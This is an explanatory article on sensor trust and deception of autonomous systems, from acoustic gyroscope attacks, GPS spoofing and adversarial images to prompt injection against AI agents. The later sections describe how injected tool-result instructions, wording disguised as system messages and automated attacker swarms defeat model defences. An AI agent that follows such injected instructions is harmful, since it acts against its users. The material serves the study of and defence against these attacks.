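# Can an AI System Be Deceived by a False Scan or a Claimed Identity? Sensor Trust in Autonomous Systems

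## How a machine comes to a false belief about what it observes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Examples include a drone that holds itself level, a car that brakes for pedestrians, and a software agent that reads a company's files and sends email on a user's behalf. Each acts on reports about its surroundings, so anyone who can shape the reports can shape what the system does. Attackers have deceived such systems. Researchers have unbalanced drones with sound, and airline crews over Europe encounter false satellite-navigation signals. People disagree about what a system's trust in its inputs should rest on and how large the danger is in practice.

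### From the world to an action

A drone hovering in still air measures its rotation with a gyroscope, a chip with microscopic parts whose movement depends on how fast the drone is turning. The chip converts this movement into a voltage and then into a number, the reading. As Fu and Xu (2018) point out in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors*, the flight software receives only a signed integer that represents the rotation. A program called an estimator combines this reading with earlier ones into a best guess of the drone's tilt and rate of turn. A machine's "belief" is just this stored guess, which it uses to choose its next action. A controller compares the guess with the position the pilot asked for and adjusts the motors.

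*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of nearly two decades of research on machines that couple software to physical processes, describes how sound can throw a level drone off balance. A tone played nearby at the pitch where the gyroscope's moving parts resonate makes them shake, and the chip reports a rotation that is not happening. The estimator includes this false reading in its estimate, and the controller tips the drone by correcting for it.

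Bulusu's notation makes the weakness easy to see. Write x for the true state of the drone, v for any disturbance to the measurement, y for the reading, x̂ for the estimator's guess, r for the goal and u for the command to the motors. Then:

y = h(x, v)

u = π(x̂, r)

The estimator computes x̂, its estimate of the true state x, from past readings and commands. The command depends on x only through the readings.

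In a car steered by cameras, a neural network labels what is in the picture, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian or a clear lane, and the car uses those labels to guess what is around it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers relevant to robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. It describes how a mislabelled object can lead to faulty reasoning, then an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement.

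Software agents can come to false beliefs through a similar chain of steps that starts with a web page or document instead of a sound wave. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier describe it in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), using a four-step model that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. They find that an attacker can exploit every step. They also argue that eliminating language models' own mistakes would not be enough, because an agent can interpret a poisoned document accurately, reason from it soundly and still end up with a false belief.

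A photograph in Fu and Xu's article shows how little checking may happen along the way. The software displays −1409°F because electromagnetic waves have disturbed the signal from a thermocouple, a simple temperature sensor. That reading is physically impossible, since it is 527 degrees Celsius below absolute zero.

### Four places to intervene

An attacker can deceive a system by tampering with the scene it observes, the signal its sensors receive, or the data reported to it, or by making a false claim about who is speaking or where the system is.

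An attacker can alter the scene and leave every sensor working properly. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, a driving system that uses a vision-language model to reason about the road. With pedestrians crossing, the model still chose to stop when a person held up a sign reading "Go Onward". It also stopped for a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers slightly changed only that sign's colours. Because plain signs often fail, the researchers built a search procedure to find wording, colour, size and placement that work across many views of a scene. The attacker in their set-up never touches the vehicle or its software.

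Ignoring all writing in the scene would not solve the problem. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports tests on edited photographs of real streets, in which a driving model told to drive ahead turned right because of the words on a billboard. The same kind of model, told to drive forward, ignored a "Road Closed" sign. A useful system has to obey the road sign and disregard the billboard, even though both are words on a board.

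An attacker who forges the signal leaves the scene unchanged and sends the sensor an input it cannot distinguish from a real one. The tone aimed at the gyroscope is one example. Fu and Xu describe another, DolphinAttack, in which a microphone's circuitry converts ultrasound, too high for people to hear, into a signal that software processes as speech. Researchers used it to give silent commands to Siri, Alexa and the voice-controlled navigation system of an Audi. Cryptography does not stop such attacks because they work through the physics of the component, before there is any message to protect.

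Spoofing is sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a genuine one, while jamming drowns out the true signal so that the receiver gets no reading. Jamming leaves a navigation unit without a position, which can trigger a warning or a switch to a backup, whereas spoofing gives it a complete but wrong position. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS are vulnerable to both, as are LiDAR sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In *GPS Interference*, a briefing from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Christina Clausnitzer explains that GPS is vulnerable because its signals are very weak, nothing in them proves where they came from, and most devices "blindly trust" what they receive.

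An attacker can also tamper with a sensor's report after the sensor has taken its reading. Many of a car's components exchange messages over a shared internal network, the CAN bus, and Bulusu notes that an attacker with access to it can inject steering or braking commands. In industrial plants, attackers can record genuine sensor messages and resend them later as if they were current, which is called a replay attack.

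An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps. Its reported data are tool results, the text that comes back from a search, a file or a security scan. If that text contains instructions and the agent follows them as if its user had written them, the attack is a prompt injection. A tool result can also mislead without containing instructions, for example by reporting that an infected machine is clean. Raghavan and Schneier stress that agents cannot avoid this exposure, because their usefulness depends on reading sources that adversaries may control.

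A message may also make claims about the exchange itself, such as that it comes from the administrator, or that the system is running in a simulation where nothing it does has consequences. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a claimed identity as a declaration of "unvalidated and unverified personal attributes". A support chatbot that resets passwords receives one from every customer.

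Unlike a typed name, which anyone can supply, a credential ties an identity to something that only the real party possesses and controls, such as a secret key. To check it, the verifier sends a fresh random value, the claimant combines that value with the secret, and the verifier tests the answer. The value has to be fresh because, as NIST notes, a digital signature gives no protection against replay. Authentication proves that a message came from a given source unaltered, but not that the message is true. Fu and Xu note that a secure processor that accepts a deceived sensor's output will put a valid signature on a false reading.

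### Faults and attacks

A worn gyroscope and one disturbed by a loudspeaker can give the same false reading. Bulusu distinguishes three stages of such a problem. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's estimate, and a failure occurs when the error exceeds a limit on which safety or the mission depends. In these terms, an attack is a fault that somebody causes on purpose.

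Deliberate errors have different statistics from those caused by wear and noise. According to Fu and Xu, an adversary controls the probability distribution of the errors and can introduce them after engineers have finished verifying the system. Two sensors that each break down once in a thousand hours will rarely break down together unless someone causes it. Standard estimators assume that noise follows a known pattern, and Bulusu cites attacks that shape the disturbance to fit that pattern.

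Interference and malfunction are hard to tell apart from inside the system. Franklin (2026) writes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, that crews who meet interference may not know at first whether the cause is their own aircraft, a technical malfunction or something affecting the wider airspace. A system can also make a mistake by rejecting accurate data. Fu and Xu report that the US weather agency NOAA found its software had discarded correct readings from a temperature sensor in Alaska as anomalies.

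### How much a reading can prove

If a system cannot always tell a forged reading from a genuine one, how far should it rely on either? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds describe how likely a hypothesis is before and after the reading. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this reading if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false.

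Suppose an obstacle is present once for every hundred times it is absent, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. A detector reports 99% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of empty roads, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9.9 to 1 that a reported obstacle is real, a probability of about 91%.

Now add a 2% chance that an attacker controls the channel, the path by which the reading reaches the system, and forges a detection whatever is on the road. A detection can then come from the attacker or from the detector:

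with an obstacle: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9902

without one: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

The likelihood ratio falls from 990 to about 47, and the probability of an obstacle falls from 91% to about 32%, although the detector is as good as before. Of 10,100 situations with these odds, 100 have an obstacle and produce about 99 detections. The other 10,000 are empty roads, which used to produce 10 false alarms and now produce about 210, of which 200 are forgeries.

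A better detector barely helps. Let φ be the chance of forgery, s the share of real obstacles that the detector reports, and a its false-alarm rate:

likelihood ratio = (φ + (1 − φ)s) / (φ + (1 − φ)a)

The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below φ, so the ratio can't exceed 1/φ, the evidence limit. With φ at 2%, the limit is 50, and switching to a perfect detector, one that misses nothing and never gives a false alarm, raises the probability of an obstacle only from 32% to 33%.

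| Chance that the channel is forged | Likelihood ratio of a detection | Probability of an obstacle | Probability with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 330 | 77% | 83% |
| 2% | 47 | 32% | 33% |
| 20% | 4.9 | 4.7% | 4.8% |

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, derives this result for testimony, where a court learns of evidence through a witness. Its "lie factor" is the probability that the witness reports a piece of evidence when it does not exist, divided by the probability that the witness reports it when it does. However strong the evidence would be if observed directly, its weight as testimony cannot exceed the inverse of the lie factor. If the lie factor is one in a thousand, testimony about a finding that would multiply the odds by a million multiplies them by about a thousand at most.

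Honest mistakes have the same effect. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) considers a suspect found through a police database search, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 of having left the sample and a DNA profile that one person in a billion shares. If the laboratory never errs, a reported match raises the odds that the suspect left the sample to a million to one. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the odds rise only to ten to one. The paper also warns against concluding that a given report is 99% certain because errors happen 1% of the time. In the obstacle example, the channel is honest 98% of the time, but only 32% of its detections are right.

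Taking more readings over the same channel does not overcome the limit, because an attacker who can forge one detection can forge five. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied systemic failures of this kind, in which one hidden cause corrupts a whole series of observations. They found that even a surprisingly low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to reach. They also showed that some analyses of the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime had understated the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

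The weak point of the calculation is the 2%, which is an assumed average. An attacker who picks the moment can make forgery nearly certain on the one occasion that matters. For a sensor that nobody wants to deceive, φ might be one in a million instead of 2%. The limit would then be a million, and the detector's own false alarms would matter far more. The probability also doesn't determine what the system should do. A car should slow down for a 32% chance of a pedestrian, but a software agent should not delete a customer's account on a 32% chance that the customer asked for it.

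### Five views of what trust should rest on

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about where to put the effort. Some would improve the system's judgement so that it recognises more forgeries. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving reasoning models more computation per answer made many attacks succeed less often, even without training against those attacks, though there were important exceptions.

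Cross-checking compares one reading with another, or with what is physically possible, so a forger has to satisfy several conditions at once. Fu and Xu want sensors that let software check their output continuously, for example by comparing two sensors that detect the same magnetic field through different physical principles.

Authentication acts on φ directly, by letting a message count only if it carries proof of its source. NIST's definition of phishing resistance concerns people logging in to accounts, but the same idea applies here, since it describes protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the claimant".

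Advocates of limiting a system's authority expect some deceptions to succeed and restrict what a deceived system can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

Sceptics accept the laboratory results but doubt that such attacks do much harm outside the lab, where attackers may be few and operators can fall back on other procedures. Franklin comes close to this view, writing that interference has become part of operations for many flight crews but does "not mean aviation is becoming unsafe". Zaremba and colleagues, who study attacks, also remark that self-driving cars rarely meet an adversary.

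## The case for training systems to see through deception

People who want to improve a system's judgement usually begin by comparing it with human sight. A classifier, a program that labels pictures, can mistake a horse for a frog after a change too slight for a person to notice. The picture still shows a horse, so the defect is in the classifier, and better training or a more capable model should reduce it.

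Judgement also works where nobody can supply proof. Pedestrians, road signs, fallen branches and most web pages have no secret keys, so a system that deals with them has to assess much of its input on content alone. Even partial success would help. In the earlier obstacle example, with a 2% chance of forgery, learning to recognise and discard three in four forgeries would raise the probability that a reported obstacle is real from 32% to about 62%.

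### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model misjudges it. To find one, the attacker solves an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the model's adjustable weights, f_θ(x) the model's answer, and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker searches for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a set S of permitted changes:

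maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

A common choice of S lets each colour value in the image move by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why such small changes can have a large effect. Their argument needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Take 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises an input by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. All 10,000 changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

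10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the model answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero, an attack that lowers the score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, changes its answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, so a model can handle a grainy camera and still be fooled by an attacker. The attacker's shift also grows with the size of the image. With 40,000 inputs it would be 4.0, even though no single input would change by more than before.

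A neural network doesn't have one weight per input, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each input changes slightly. They shifted every input by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. This single step made one network misread 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, which people could still read easily. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

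The attack works on deep networks, but researchers dispute whether the linear argument explains why. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a network's response bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the response is nearly linear there.

Researchers later extended the idea from image files to physical objects. In the best-known case, from 2018, a method called RP2 used stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign. Li and colleagues classify it as a "white-box" attack, meaning that the attackers had full access to the model, and the classifier was trained on academic collections of road-sign photographs. The attack showed that a printed change can still fool a classifier when seen through a camera, but it is weak evidence about the sign readers in commercial cars.

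### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the lesson. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the average loss on the training images is small. Adversarial training tries to make the average *worst-case* loss small, with E standing for the average over training images:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The training program alternates between the two halves of this formula. In the recipe used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), it first attacks the current model in ten moves. Each move shifts every colour value by 2 steps in the direction that raises the loss, and the program limits the total change to 8 steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Each round takes about nine times as much computation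 as a round of ordinary training.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, to argue that adjusting a network's weights to lower the loss on the worst altered image also lowers the worst-case loss, even though a different alteration may become the worst once the weights change. The theorem requires that the loss be smooth and that the attack find the true maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

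Training has to use real attacks, because random noise is a poor substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the size allowed for the attack, it still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked digits cut the error from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

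RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well models resist attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. An ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but none once an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The model from the 2017 paper reaches 44.04% under attack. The leading model, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained partly on 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.71%. It dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

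The same leaderboard has plenty of defences that looked better than they were. One from 2020 labels 91% of ordinary images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading model, seemed to raise its score to 75.28%, but an attack designed for the modification lowered that to 73.10%. The task also gets much harder with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%.

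Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models by comparing each with ordinary models, including ones of the same or a closely related design. The averages for three benchmarks appear below. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Benchmark | Permitted change per colour value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Points of ordinary accuracy lost |
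|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

For CIFAR-100, the loss is 14.0 points when only models with exactly matching designs are compared. Across all the comparisons by design, Bunzel found only two robust models that beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point.

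Whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 is right about 99.5% of the time on unaltered images, against 93.68% for the leading robust model. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of all the images it sees. Below that rate, the case for the robust model depends on mistakes being most harmful on attacked images. That is plausible for stop signs, but it is a judgement about consequences, which accuracy figures don't measure.

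### What a certificate covers

A score on RobustBench holds against the attacks that people have tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a proof instead. Their method wraps around any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise of strength σ to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the commonest label. Let p_A be the probability of the commonest label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change shorter than the certified radius R can then alter the answer:

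R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image overlap heavily, so the classifier can't treat the two groups very differently. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would treat them as differently as possible. For that classifier, a shift of 0.64, which is 1.28 times the noise, turns a 90% majority into an even split. Any real classifier with the same majority does at least as well. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates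 it from samples, and the guarantee holds with a probability that the user can set as close to certainty as they like.

A change of length 0.64 can move one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet picture, it moves each by less than half a step. The 4-step changes in the ImageNet row of the table are nearly ten times as long. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but removes detail. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3.0, they could certify 12%, using a classifier that was right on 44% of unaltered images.

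The guarantee is also specific to one way of measuring change, the length just described. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) derives upper limits on what smoothing can certify under other measures. These limits are especially low when the image is large and the attacker may change every value slightly.

For a car or a drone, attacks that don't depend on small changes matter more. A sticker 20 pixels square that shifts each of its 1,200 colour values by half the range is a change of length 17, far outside any of these radii. A person who holds up a misleading sign, or an attacker who replays yesterday's video, doesn't alter a true image. The classifier receives the false image itself, and the certificate guarantees a stable label for that image. Forged laser echoes sent to a LiDAR sensor have the same effect. Even an infinite radius would not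 keep the system from being deceived by such attacks.

### How far training can go

More computing power alone may not solve even the problem of small changes. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, then fitted curves to predict the results of larger runs. On CIFAR-10, the predicted accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They expected better training methods to help more than scale.

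The researchers also wanted to know why the curves stop short of 100%, so three of them labelled the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best model had misread. Assuming the three would have been right on the other 7,371, their average accuracy was 90.46%, almost exactly where the curves flatten. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left no clear picture of the labelled object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer, because the altered picture now looked like something else.

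Some of the failures the benchmark counts come from invalid images, which a better perceiver would also get wrong. With those images removed, the model still scored only 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. But the human estimate is based on just three raters from the research team, and the images were not designed to fool them. An attack aimed at people might well lower their score.

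Earlier experiments suggest that images altered to fool a network can also mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues recount that Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ordinary networks, and the changes misled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) computed small changes against networks that had already undergone robust training. Those changes misled people far more easily, and extra time did not always help. One reading is that robust training pushes a network towards the features that people rely on, as its advocates hoped, but that the network then also shares some human weaknesses. If so, an attacker could still fool a network that performs as well as a person.

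### Teaching a language model whose instructions count

A language model reads its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, so an order in the email looks much like any other order. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, a scheme called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules outrank the user's requests, and text inside a tool result counts only as information. In a typical exercise, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the order.

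Results on fixed tests have been good. Attacks with pre-written wording had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026).

People writing fresh attacks did better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with help from several AI laboratories, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks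 reused from that contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

A per-attempt success rate can understate the risk, because attackers rarely stop at one attempt. Successes in the contest rose in step with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 63%. However, the contest favored attackers. They saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and most of the models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues present their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

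### When the attacker adapts

A defence can score well because it is strong or because it was tested on familiar attacks. To distinguish the two, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

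Two of the defences, Meta SecAlign and StruQ, were trained this way. Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of attacks on a standard fixed test, but 96% when an attack program kept rewriting its injected text and retaining whatever worked best. StruQ, which is trained to keep instructions apart from data, failed in every case the researchers tried. Many of the successful injections were written to look like messages from the system itself, so the models had learned to resist familiar injections without learning to tell where a message came from.

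Classifiers that scan text for injections did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the search attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The team still thinks such filters are worth having because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

The strongest recent models have since become harder to attack, so Kurakin and colleagues returned to the question. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on an ordinary request, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last tool result carries an injected instruction to do something unrelated, such as logging a patient's vital signs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the exact tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. The attacker was a swarm of AI agents, divided into teams, that tried different wordings, shared notes on a whiteboard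 and studied one another's best attempts.

The swarm could reliably trick even models that had looked robust on the Gray Swan attacks. All the target models became easier to trick as the attacking model became more capable. Three openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, resisted poorly despite scoring well on general ability.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose injected instructions that mostly did no direct harm. A model that refuses to leak a password may be responding to the danger of leaking passwords, and may still follow a web page's instructions when they look harmless. Harmless steps can also add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they amount to ransomware. However, a model that logs some vital signs on an injected instruction might still refuse to send out a password. The researchers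 also switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use, so their result applies to the model alone, not the finished product.

Few attackers can watch their target react to thousands of trial messages, so adaptive attacks may not closely resemble real ones. But an attacker can buy access to the same model, test messages in private and send only the wording that works. Evaluations can also miss whole families of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) treats robustness as a worst-case property, so a test that omits one technique can overstate a model's safety, however thoroughly it covers the others. It cites experiments in which attackers with full access to the model defeated each of eight agent defences more than half the time.

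Nasr and colleagues compare this to what happened with images. Training against a fixed set of altered pictures never gave lasting protection, and real gains came only when the program searched for new attacks throughout training. The search is harder with text, because words change in jumps while pixels change smoothly. One well-known method needs 256,000 queries to the model to find a single attack string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The nearest equivalent for text so far is GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues, 2026), which Kurakin and colleagues describe as training an attacking model and then using it in self-play to strengthen the defender. If the experience with images carries over, the defender will resist the kinds of attack the attacking model can invent, so the range of attacks it resists will depend on that model.

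This makes it uncertain whether greater capability alone will make models harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. Attackers also benefit from the same advances, as the swarm experiment showed. A model that ranks instructions correctly can still be fooled by a false tool result that contains no instructions.

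## The case for checking sensors against each other and against physics

Better training won't help a system detect a false reading that looks entirely normal. Control engineers, who design the software that keeps power plants, aircraft and factories steady, therefore put little weight on how any single reading looks and check it against other readings and a model of how the physical system can change. Using separate channels also raises the limit on how much evidence the readings can provide. If each of two channels has a 2% chance of forgery, and the forgeries happen independently, agreement between the two can raise the odds of a hypothesis up to 2,500-fold, compared with 50-fold for one channel.

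### Outvoting false readings

Three thermometers in one tank read 50, 50 and 90 degrees. If an attacker controls at most one of them, the temperature is 50, because a true value of 90 would mean that two were false. If the attacker may control two, the readings don't determine the temperature, since the one uncompromised thermometer could be the one at 90. Five thermometers would be enough, because three correct readings would outnumber two forged ones. In general, a system can recover the true value despite q compromised sensors if at least 2q + 1 sensors measure the same quantity.

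Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than working out which reading is correct. If two thermometers measuring the same thing read 50 and 90, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't reveal which. A pump can shut down when its sensors disagree, but an aircraft in flight still needs a correct altitude reading.

Uncompromised thermometers rarely agree exactly, so the software also needs a rule for combining their readings. The average of 50, 50 and 90 is 63.3, and an attacker who changes the 90 to 900 raises it to 333.3. The median, the middle value, is 50 in both cases. If two of five thermometers are compromised and the other three read 49, 50 and 51, the median stays between 49 and 51 whatever the compromised ones report. An attacker can still move the median within that range, and a shift that small looks like ordinary noise.

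Some sensors report a range instead of a single number. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which counts how many ranges contain each possible value and picks the region where the most overlap. The algorithm tolerates compromised sensors only if they make up fewer than a third of the total, while a majority vote tolerates fewer than half. The stricter limit is typical of networks in which no trusted computer receives every reading.

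In a swarm of drones or a group of backup computers, each member receives messages from the others separately, so a compromised member can report a reading of 50 to one and 90 to another. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Suppose computer C sends its sensor reading to A and B. A receives 50 from C, but B reports that C sent 90. A can't tell whether C sent conflicting readings or B altered the one it passed on.

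A fourth computer, D, resolves this. A, B and D each receive a value from C, pass it on to one another, and take the majority of the three values they hold. If B alters its copy, A and D each still hold two 50s. If C sends conflicting values, A, B and D end up with the same three values, so they make the same choice. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree despite f compromised ones.

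If the computers sign their messages, A and B can prove that C contradicted itself, so three computers are enough when every message arrives on time. If messages can be late, the group needs the larger number again. A group of n members can't wait for more than n − f answers, because f compromised members may never reply. But the members who haven't replied might be honest and slow, in which case f of the answers received are false. The other n − 2f answers are honest and must outnumber the false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

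*CRSF* (2026) puts this into practice with four servers that jointly combine readings from up to 261 simulated sensors. It kept working with one server down and the maximum number of faulty sensors. This was a mild test, because the faulty parts stayed silent rather than sending false values. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) adds a model of how errors develop in a drone swarm over time. In simulation, its method was right 99.92% of the time, and 99.08% when it underestimated the model's parameters by 20%. These trials varied the model's parameters, so they don't show how the method would perform against attackers with a different strategy.

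### Sensors that measure different things

Most machines measure several quantities, and physics connects them. The state of a cart on a track, for example, is its position and speed. Two position readings a second apart reveal its speed. Speed readings show how far the cart has moved, but not where it started.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They write the readings at step t as

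y(t) = C Aᵗ x + a(t)

Here x is the starting state, A moves the state forward by one step, C turns a state into the readings that uncompromised sensors would give, and a(t) is what the attacker adds to those readings. The attacker may add any amount, but only to q sensors, and these stay the same throughout because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than collecting a few readings.

The result depends on how many sensors can tell any two states apart, meaning that their readings would differ between the two at some step. The true state can be recovered despite any q compromised sensors exactly when, for every pair of states, more than 2q sensors can tell them apart. To see why, suppose that only 2q sensors can tell states P and Q apart. When the true state is P, the attacker can make q of these sensors report what they would in Q. When the true state is Q, the attacker can make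 the other q report what they would in P. The readings are the same in both cases, so no program can tell which state is the true one, however much computing power it has.

Engineers call a system observable if uncorrupted readings, collected over time, determine its state. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives the condition that the system must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed. For identical thermometers, this is the same as the majority rule, since removing any 2q from 2q + 1 leaves one.

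The condition can be much harder to meet when sensors measure different things. Suppose the cart has two position sensors and five speed sensors. If the position sensors read 50 and 90 and every speed sensor reads zero, the system can't tell which position is right. Waiting doesn't help, because the speed sensors would keep reading zero whether the cart was standing still at 50 or at 90. Only the two position sensors can distinguish these states, so the system can't recover if even one of them is compromised, whereas seven position sensors could tolerate three false ones.

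Fawzi and colleagues showed that changing how the system moves can remove this weakness. Suppose a controller on the cart, with its own protected wiring, always pulls the cart towards a mark on the track, as a spring would. The pull at 90 then differs from the pull at 50, and so do the resulting speed readings. All seven sensors now help to distinguish the two positions, so the system can tolerate three false ones. The general proof covers any system that a single control input can steer. Engineers can still choose almost any settling speed, but the proof assumes the attacker can't reach the local controller.

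The requirement is also looser if the system needs to know only part of its state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a monitor for a mobile-phone network controlled by a trained program. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified program when the network nears an unsafe condition, so it needs to know only which side of the safety boundary the network is on. On the test network, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it needed the full state, two if safety depended on outages in individual cells, and three if safety depended only on the total load.

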